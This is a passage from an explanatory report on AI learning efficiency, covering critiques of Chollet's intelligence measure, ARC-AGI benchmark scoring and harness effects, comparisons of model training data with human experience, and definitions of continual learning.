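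The weighting has critics too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones that don't. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the principle. Chollet's example of points on a line also shows that the simplest fit can fail, and his formula gives no credit for tasks on which the simplest fit is good enough.

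### Can anyone measure it?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score exactly, because it depends on the lengths of the shortest programs. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of those will ever finish running. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable estimate can even stay within a fixed distance of the true lengths.

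Universal intelligence has a similar problem. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is computable only asymptotically, so turning it into a practical test isn't straightforward. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition and a test serve different purposes. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all, which nobody can fully check. If they defined it as one that passes a certain set of tests, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed. Chollet makes a more modest claim for his formula, calling it a "North Star" for research and suggesting that developers could aim for a computable approximation.

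Gurevich's other criticism is more serious, because it would apply even if the lengths were known. The length of a program depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because switching languages changes lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but generalization difficulty is a ratio of two lengths, and a fixed amount can change a ratio greatly. If the lengths are 1 bit and 100 bits, the ratio is 1/100. In a language that makes both programs a million bits longer, the ratio is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from very low generalization difficulty to nearly the highest possible.

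Gurevich accepts that having researchers agree on one simple language would work in principle, but he doesn't find the formal version convincing and thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on it. That seems right to me, because the advice to take account of knowledge and practice before comparing learners applies whatever the language, even though the 0.16 and 0.50 in the card game have no meaning until someone chooses one.

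That advice is hard to follow with a language model, because what counts as a prior depends on when learning is taken to start. The trillions of tokens in pretraining are experience if learning starts from random weights, but they are priors if it starts at deployment, and then only what the model encounters in use counts as experience. Starting at deployment also lowers the generalization difficulty of any task the training data covered, so the model looks more like system A.

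Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. His test, ARC, assumes little beyond basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and space that people seem to have from birth. A language model starts with far more knowledge than that, so any comparison with people is rough.

### Is it intelligence?

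Gurevich regards efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad idea reduces to it. When he asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, about the definition, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Defenders could accept this for some kinds of learning and say that adults gain skill rather than intelligence, but most people don't use the word "intelligence" that way.

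Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. One student may learn quickly up to 90% and then slow down, while another starts slowly but learns faster beyond 90%. Chollet's fixed threshold allows us to rank the students at any one level of skill, but the ranking can reverse at another, so there is no single answer to which student learns more efficiently.

A more serious difficulty is that a frozen model, which no longer learns, gets no credit under Chollet's formula for a job it already does perfectly, although its owner may find it extremely useful. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) makes the same point about his own efficiency measure, which divides the useful information a system gains by the energy it uses. A system that stops gaining information has zero efficiency, but he doesn't think it has zero intelligence. He proposes scoring capability separately,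 as the range of conditions in which a system succeeds.

His example has three very simple agents that each observe two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. The first agent learns the rule, the second memorises every combination, and the third memorises only the irrelevant bit. The first two are 100% accurate in training, but across 1,000 varied environments with up to four irrelevant bits, the rule learner scores 1.00 for capability and the memoriser 0.54. The rule learner is also 50% more efficient. The third agent scores zero on both measures, although it uses as much energy as the first.

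Keeping the scores separate also prevents some arguments that arise only because people define AGI differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on performance, but not under definitions based on acquiring skills. Those systems are now out of date, but two people could still agree on everything a model can do and disagree about whether it is AGI.

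Chollet says his definition of intelligence is not the "one true" definition, and the argument about temporary gaps doesn't depend on it being so. Whether or not we call it intelligence, learning efficiency is worth measuring separately from skill, because two systems with identical test scores today could have very different gaps a year from now.

### One task at a time

For that argument, how much experience a system still needs matters more than its score on Chollet's formula, because the time it takes to close a gap depends on that amount, wherever the system's starting knowledge came from. In the card game, A needed 800 bits of practice and B needed 1,000, so at the same rate of practice A would close its gap first, even with a third of B's score. An employer who wanted a card player should choose A, but B is probably the better choice for a job that neither developer had prepared for.

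The formula also leaves out retention. Chollet assumes, for simplicity, that a learner begins every new task with only its built-in knowledge. A system that learned bookkeeping and then forgot all of it while learning payroll would therefore get the same score as one that kept both skills.

He says that the framework could readily extend to learners that carry knowledge from one task to the next, but he doesn't work out how. One obvious way would be to count what the system remembers from January as priors in February. But a system that remembered its bookkeeping would then have less to work out about payroll, and could score lower than one that had forgotten it.

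## Tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score, but a test can approximate it by using tasks that no one has prepared for and limiting practice. Chollet published such a test with his definition in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop, has released two harder versions. The best AI scores on the newest, ARC-AGI-3, rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November, though much of that rise depended on what information the software around the model let it keep from one move to the next.

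### Two sets of grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The test-taker works out the rule behind the change and applies it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed outline with red. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. The test-taker has only the examples to learn the rule from, so the percentage of puzzles solved roughly measures how much a system can learn from a few examples.

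Early results were poor, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper on the newest version. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the puzzles. Making language models larger hardly helped. Progress came in 2024, when one competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which changes some of a model's weights while it works on its current input. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, were then another breakthrough.

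ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles look like the earlier ones, but the rules combine several steps, and people need about five minutes for each instead of 30 seconds. That year's best competition entry solved 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

Some of this improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the answers automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.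 This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, and that the puzzles had become a test of what Chollet calls priors as well as of learning. It doesn't show how badly the model would have done without that material.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. This is the first version in which the test-taker decides what experience to gather. Nothing on the screen changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

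Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only the kind of basic knowledge that the earlier ARC puzzles assumed. They also tried to make each game unlike the others. They treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs joined together. This test applies the idea behind Chollet's formula, that shared information shows up as a shorter program.

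The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, in two sets of 55. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. Unless stated otherwise, scores in this section come from the "semi-private" set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

To find out how well people do on the games, the foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them a fixed fee for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Each person could attempt each game only once. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

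ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%, which means that at least one person could finish each game. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 successful attempts out of 342, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

### How the score counts experience

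A system's score depends on how many actions it takes to complete each level, compared with a human baseline. Each action produces a new observation, so the count roughly measures how much experience the system needed. The system can think for any length of time between actions without lowering its score.

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If five people completed it in 12, 15, 20, 24 and 31 actions, the baseline is 20. Until April 2026 the foundation used the second-best player's count, which here would be 15, but it found that one lucky early choice could determine the baseline.

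The score for a level is:

level score = min(1.15, human baseline / AI's actions)²

An AI that takes 25 actions on this level scores (20/25)² = 64%. With 40 actions it scores 25%, and with 100 it scores 4%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes blind trial and error. The limit of 1.15 prevents an unusually short solution from dominating the result.

Later levels count for more. Each level's weight is its number, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. An AI that matched the human baseline on the first four levels and completed no others would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or about 48%. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the final result is the average over all games.

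Two features of this measure affect what a high score means. It counts every action, including those that only carry out a plan the player has already worked out. Walking down a familiar corridor would add nothing to experience in Chollet's formula, but here it counts as much as exploring a new one. The baseline also leaves out people who failed the level, so on hard levels it represents a fairly good player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

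### Why the early models failed

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the four leading models that the foundation tested at the launch in March. A model that completed only the first level of every six-level game at human speed would score 4.8%, so the models were failing even most of the tutorial levels.

Their successors did no better, with 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff reviewed 160 replays of these two models. AI tools compared each run to a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. Three kinds of failure recurred.

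In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In one game, the player has to turn a container the right way and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth step, Opus had seen both the turning and the dipping, but it never combined them into a plan.

Models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many other old ones, then wasted actions on moves that suited those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks down bricks with a ball. Prior knowledge usually reduces the experience a learner needs, but here it had the opposite effect.

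The remaining pattern was winning a level without working out why. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets until the run ended. It scored 2.04% for that game.

These were partly failures of learning, but OpenAI found that the harness used in the replayed runs caused much of the trouble.

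### What a model keeps between moves

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 receives a separate request for each move. It reasons in private, then replies with an action and, optionally, a brief note. The foundation's own harness, now called the Standard harness, included these replies in later requests but discarded the reasoning behind them.

According to OpenAI's account from July, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold only about 42 screens, even at one character per cell. In a game lasting hundreds of moves, the model would lose access to its early discoveries.

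OpenAI changed the harness for its model GPT-5.6 Sol to keep the private reasoning and to use compaction, which replaces older material with a summary when the history grows too long. Under the original harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. With the changes and the same weights, its public score rose to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. Poor memory therefore explained much of the low public score, but even with better memory Sol fell short of OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

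It is unclear how much help of this kind a test of learning should allow. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a harness that made models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything observed so far, and plan with it. Sol scored 95% on the public games with this harness, again with unchanged weights. When a game went badly, the method reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, so not every score came from a first attempt.

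The foundation objects that a score achieved with a harness designed for these games partly reflects the designer's skill. Chollet similarly credits the engineer who writes a program to pass one kind of IQ test. The foundation had asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

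Keeping a model's reasoning is different because OpenAI offers that setting to all developers and didn't invent it for ARC. Chollet replied, according to The Decoder, that such general-purpose settings are acceptable as long as testers state them along with the cost, though he acknowledged that results from different companies would then be harder to compare. The foundation now reports two scores for many models, one with the Standard harness and one with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the reasoning and uses compaction.

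### The same weights, with and without their reasoning

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to do very well on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Three models released since then also scored higher with the adapter, by 16 to 48 points.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
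|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for the last three models come from ARC Prize's list of results and, for the Standard harness, from a news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The order of the models depends on the harness, with Fable leading on the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 on the adapter.

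TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra, about two months later, scored 62.7%. So Astra was far better at these games even when it had to rely on its own notes, which it wrote in a shorthand it had developed. One note recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing.

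In some conditions, the harness made a bigger difference than the 37 points between Astra's two best scores. OpenAI's models have settings for how much they reason before replying. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. This makes sense if a model that reasons at length can work the game out again before each move, while one that reasons briefly needs to remember what it concluded earlier.

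The results at the lowest setting, "none", are harder to explain. Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness, twice its score at "low". Perhaps it reasoned in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The adapter still raised the score to 96.7%, even though there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or some other difference between the two harnesses, probably accounts for much of the gap, so it would be wrong to attribute all 37 points to retained reasoning.

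These results show that learning efficiency and memory are hard to separate, even in a game that takes a person less than ten minutes. A learner that forgets why it tried something has to take more actions to find out again, so it looks like a slow learner. With the same weights, Astra learned the games less efficiently than the human baseline in one harness and more efficiently in the other.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every model the same information and leaves note-taking up to the model. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the adapter seems closer to the conditions for the people tested, who had no notepad and could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

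### What Astra's results show about learning

The action counts are the strongest evidence of fast learning. In the run with the adapter at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people, even in games the models could solve. Instead, leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

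By this measure, an AI can now learn an unfamiliar game from as little experience as a fairly good human player needs. This supports the premise, in the argument about temporary gaps, that a system could learn from about as little experience as a person. But the games provide very favourable conditions for learning. Each action has an immediate and visible result, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and completing a level confirms that the player did something right. The earlier examples of seven-year loans and noisy viewing figures have none of these advantages.

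ARC Prize has a similar reservation. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but not proof of AGI, because the games have a narrow format and fixed rules and goals, while the real world is complex and open-ended. It had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't be proof either.

Practice on similar games could also have contributed. Astra appeared more than a year after the foundation published its first sample games, and the foundation warned in its paper that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games. Such training would help less on the private games because their mechanics are different, and no published evidence shows that OpenAI used it. The model would still have to work out the rules of each new game, but it would start with a better idea of how such games tend to work.

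The models also use far more computing than the action count suggests. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimated that the energy a brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. So computing power could still limit which gaps are worth closing, as Greenblatt argued.

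The cost may fall quickly. The ARC Prize competition, whose results came out on December 4, requires entries to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, and that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 part with 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using one graphics processor for nine hours. It ran an openly available model from Alibaba, compressed to fit the hardware. As it played the test games, the system kept its weights unchanged and wrote confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code to its own files, which it consulted after the earlier material had left its context window.

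### Nothing carries over to the next game

ARC Prize has described carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning. In this report's terms it is in-context learning, and Astra starts each new game as the same model. The human testers, by contrast, played about nine games in a session, so by the ninth they knew roughly what to expect.

A small change to the procedure would test retention. The foundation could have people and models play 20 games in a row, then replay the first one a month later. People would presumably remember some of the rules and need fewer actions. A frozen model without saved notes would have to work out the rules again, and should need about as many actions as before. For a model with notes, the result would depend on how well the notes recorded what it had learned, and on whether it could find the right ones among those from the 19 other games. The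 foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027, but Faisal says its aim is to find out whether AI can invent new ideas.

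## How much experience people and models need

GPT-6 Astra learned an ARC game in fewer moves than a good human player, but OpenAI had already trained it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People seem to need much less prior experience. How much less depends on what counts as experience and whether evolution provided some of their training.

### Words heard and hours played

The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Solar Open 2 was pretrained on about 12 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is 9 trillion words, or at least 90,000 times as many as the child hears. This excludes the text used to train the older model whose weights its developers reused. For the largest models, *pretraining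 progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Patel's site in 2026, gives a loose figure of "hundreds of trillions of tokens". At 200 trillion tokens, the ratio would be 1.5 million to one.

But the model also gains skills the 13-year-old lacks, such as discussing tax law and organic chemistry in a dozen languages. The gap in how much text they need to learn ordinary English is probably much smaller. In 2023, the first year of the BabyLM competition, the best entries were trained on no more than 100 million words. They beat some models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests, which mostly cover grammar and simple understanding.

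A child also learns from more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received roughly 115 trillion bytes through the eyes. At four bytes per token, Solar Open 2's text comes to 48 trillion bytes, so by this count the child has had more data than the model. Most of the child's data is repetition, though, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, and Chollet's measure of experience doesn't count repeated information that the learner has already absorbed. Blind children also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't explain how children learn language from trillions fewer words than the model.

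The ratio is similar in games. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota 2, or about 394 million hours. A professional with 20,000 hours of play would have had about a twenty-thousandth of that experience. This comparison is unfair in a different way, because OpenAI Five started from random weights, while the professional already knew what a map, an enemy and a team were.

### Three kinds of efficiency

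Arguments about whether AI learns efficiently often mix up three measures. Compute efficiency is how much skill a model gains per arithmetic operation in training. Sample efficiency in training is how few examples a model needs to learn a skill by updating its weights. Sample efficiency in the context window is how few examples it needs when its weights are fixed. Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence only about the third.

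A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. The usual estimate of the computing needed for pretraining, which the experiment on Patel's site also uses, is:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose a developer finds three new ways to reach the same level of skill with half the operations.

| Method | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |
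| Smaller model | 50 billion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Less text | 100 billion | 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Much smaller model, more text | 25 billion | 20 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |

All three double compute efficiency. One halves the text needed, one leaves it alone and one doubles it.

Developers often prefer to train small models on a lot of text, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. According to *pretraining progress is mostly data*, leading models get up to 100 times more training than would be best if training were the only cost. The number of tokens a developer uses is therefore partly a business decision, and it is higher than the model would have needed if text had been expensive.

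### What measured progress leaves open

The best-known estimates of algorithmic progress concern compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes from the same Llama family, which keeps the training method constant, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the number of operations needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

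The estimate is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of four, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. More importantly for learning efficiency, the equation doesn't include the number of tokens, so any of the three methods in the table would raise b by the same amount.

The same problem affects newer evidence from inside the companies. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses since 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, he wrote that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out. A reply there notes that the largest models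 may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

This is strong evidence that capable models now take less computation to train, but it is very little evidence about how much text they need. By the formula above, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion weights on 170 trillion tokens.

The loss alone also doesn't show whether a model has become a better learner. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a pretrained model compresses text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss, measured on the company's own code, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. A better learner would produce such a drop, but so would a larger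 model, more text or better text.

The experiment on Patel's site separates some of these causes, though only for small models and up to 2025. It trained models with combinations of publicly known training recipes (the network's design and the training algorithm) and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019. Newer text cut the computing needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress.

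In standard scaling results, the best number of tokens grows roughly with the square root of the available compute. If that held here, the better recipes would have reduced the text needed by a factor of about 1.9 in six years. This conversion is rough, and the experiment may miss improvements that only help large models, but 1.9 is still very small compared with 90,000.

Developers can improve a model by filtering the whole internet for useful pages, but an AI learning one podcast host's taste has only the corrections the host happens to give. It would benefit from a better training method but hardly at all from better filtering.

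### One verdict after thousands of steps

Another difficulty with learning from practice is that a model finds out little from each attempt. Pretraining error offers a way to measure this. As *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains, the error is in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. A token with a probability of one half carries one bit of information, and a token with a probability of one eighth carries three. A model that averages one bit per token gets 20,000 bits from reading 20,000 tokens.

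Now suppose that the model writes 20,000 tokens over 4,000 steps while trying to repair a large program, and at the end an automatic test reports only whether the program works. If the chance of success is p, the verdict carries on average:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This average is at most one bit per attempt, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the average is 0.08 bits. Those 100 attempts take two million tokens and yield about eight bits, nearly seven of them from the one success.

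The verdict also doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. Identifying one bad step among 4,000 takes about 12 bits, so even an ideal method would need at least 12 verdicts. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs many more, because it makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the useless ones, and relies on averaging over many attempts to distinguish useful steps from useless ones.

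A bit of text and a bit of reward aren't equally useful. Many of the 20,000 bits in a document concern details such as whether its author wrote "big" or "large", while the verdict is about exactly what the developer wants. A pretrained model that can already do the task sometimes may also need only a few bits to do it more reliably. This probably helps explain why reinforcement learning works as well as it does. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical pretraining losses, yet 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

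A test can supply more information per attempt if someone writes separate checkpoints for it. With 20 checkpoints, it can supply up to 20 bits. The error messages a model reads during the attempt contain far more information than the final verdict. The model can use them while they remain in the context window, but training on the verdict alone doesn't teach it to predict them. A person who spends a day on a failed repair usually learns several things about the program.

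How much this limits AI is uncertain. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, based on OpenAI's published charts, that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to give a boost similar to one generation of GPT. Most of the Claude models of 2026 can't have had such an increase. To finish below 10²⁶ operations after a millionfold increase, their reinforcement learning would have had to start below 10²⁰, only ten times the largest of the tiny training runs in the experiment on Patel's site. Their improvement must have come from somewhere else, such as better pretraining or better use of each attempt.

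### Does evolution count as training?

All these comparisons count human experience from birth. One objection is that people are born with the results of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, so pretraining should be compared with evolution, and only what comes after it with a human life. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, took this view in a 2025 interview with Patel, calling pretraining a kind of "crappy evolution". His example was a newborn zebra, which can run very soon after birth without having learned to by trial and error.

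The usual reply is that the genome is too small. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries at most two bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits in total, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so even if the genome did nothing except describe the brain, it would have only one bit for every 16,000 connections. By comparison, a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 2 million megabytes. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained network and must instead contain instructions for growing one that learns.

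This reply is a good argument against the idea that people inherit a large store of facts, but it doesn't show that their head start is small. At one bit per token, all the words a child hears by 13 carry about 130 million bits, so the genome has room for nearly 50 times as much information as the child gets from language. Most of the genome either serves other purposes, such as building a liver, or has no known function. But a few million well-chosen bits about how to learn, what to pay attention to and what to find rewarding could greatly reduce the amount of experience a person needs.

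At the same rate, Solar Open 2's 12 trillion tokens carry about 1,900 times as many bits as the whole genome could hold, so evolution can't have stored the equivalent of all that text there. If people do need so much less information, either most of those bits are unnecessary for human skills, or people have a better way of learning.

Language is also a hard case for the evolutionary explanation. A baby adopted from Korea into a Brazilian family grows up speaking Portuguese, so genes don't supply vocabulary, and whatever they do supply must work for any language. That looks more like a learning algorithm with some useful biases than pretraining on text. Sutskever drew a similar conclusion from people's skill at mathematics and programming.

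Neither side's argument rules out the possibility that evolution gave people both prior knowledge and a better learning algorithm. Which contributed more matters less for an AI already in use than for a developer choosing what to research. If most of the human advantage is prior knowledge, pretraining may be a reasonable, if wasteful, substitute for evolution, and the relevant comparison with people is how quickly a pretrained model learns something new. If the advantage is mostly a better algorithm, someone might find that algorithm and train models without most of the text they now use.

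### Training on less text

Researchers looking for an algorithm that learns from less text usually fix the amount of text and let everything else vary. The BabyLM competition, for example, has divisions for 10 million and 100 million words. In its 2024 round, entries that used more computing power tended to score higher, even though they had no more text than the others. One reason is that a model can train on the same text many times. For 2025, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text so that computing power mattered less.

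Training repeatedly on the same texts normally stops helping after a while, because the model begins to memorise their incidental details. *pretraining progress is mostly data* mentions this as a reason not to filter training data too strictly, since dozens of passes over a small, excellent collection work less well than fewer passes over a larger, lower-quality one.

In the 2025 paper *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and three colleagues at Stanford studied how well a developer could train a model with 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computing. The best setting for weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorising, was about 30 times the usual one. With that setting, performance kept improving as models got larger, instead of getting worse. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further.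 By extrapolating these trends, the team estimated that the combination could match the ordinary method with 5.17 times less text. A single model an eighth of the size of the group could learn to imitate the group and keep 83% of the benefit from averaging.

Q Labs, a small research company, set up an open contest on a similar problem, using 100 million tokens of training data. In early 2026 it reported that a group of large models trained on that data could match an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. Another laboratory, Flapping Airplanes, launched in January 2026 with $180 million to find ways of training AI on far less data.

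Savings of five or ten times are large for a field in which better recipes may have saved a factor of two in six years. But they require a great deal of extra computing, whereas developers usually use more data to save computing, and they leave most of a 90,000-fold gap in place. The Stanford team got its largest saving by further training an already pretrained model on mathematical text, where its methods needed 17.5 times less of that text than the usual approach. This is closer to the situation of a deployed model that has to learn a new subject, although the text still ran to billions of tokens.

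## What continual learning is and why deployed models lack it

The ability to learn from less text would help a deployed model only if the model kept what it learned. Current models mostly can't store new learning in their weights after deployment, and researchers have known one of the main reasons since 1989.

### Where a system keeps its lessons

A system is a continual learner if experience in deployment makes lasting changes to it, even if it learns poorly. It is more effective if it needs less experience, learns more useful things, and keeps more of its older skills. By this definition, a spelling checker that adds a word to its dictionary whenever the user clicks "add" is a continual learner, though a weak one. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) uses a stricter definition that includes efficiency and long-term stability.

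The lasting change doesn't have to be in the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) divides a system into its weights and whatever its harness keeps between interactions, and describes learning as a rule that updates them:

(new weights, new harness state) = update(weights, harness state, experience)

When the model is frozen, only the harness state changes. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels by where the change happens.

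| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The context window | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | An external store, such as notes | Across sessions |
| Parameter-based | The weights or other parameters | Across sessions |

Many chat products have already reached the storage-based level, since they save notes about their users.

If a coding assistant breaks something, writes itself a note about the cause, and avoids the mistake the following week, it has learned, even though its weights didn't change. But if the user wrote the note, the user did most of the learning. Storing information isn't enough by itself to count as learning. The essay *Continual Learning* describes a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A list would fix that, but the robot would learn something only if it used the list to work out, say, that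 the cactus needs less water. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes tests that give a system a history to consult from tests in which feedback improves its later behaviour.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases and one-off fine-tuning from continual learning because the system doesn't adapt by itself. By that definition, a model that its developer retrains every month is not a continual learner. That seems right if the developer decides each month what to teach it. But Cursor trains its Composer model on its users' coding sessions and can replace it every five hours. Each version is frozen, but the service learns from use with little delay, so it makes more sense to call the service a continual learner than to call the model one.

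A very long session would also provide some of the benefits of continual learning. If a session could run for three months, the model could use what it learned throughout a three-month project. But it would start the next project without those lessons, and no other copy of the model would have learned them.

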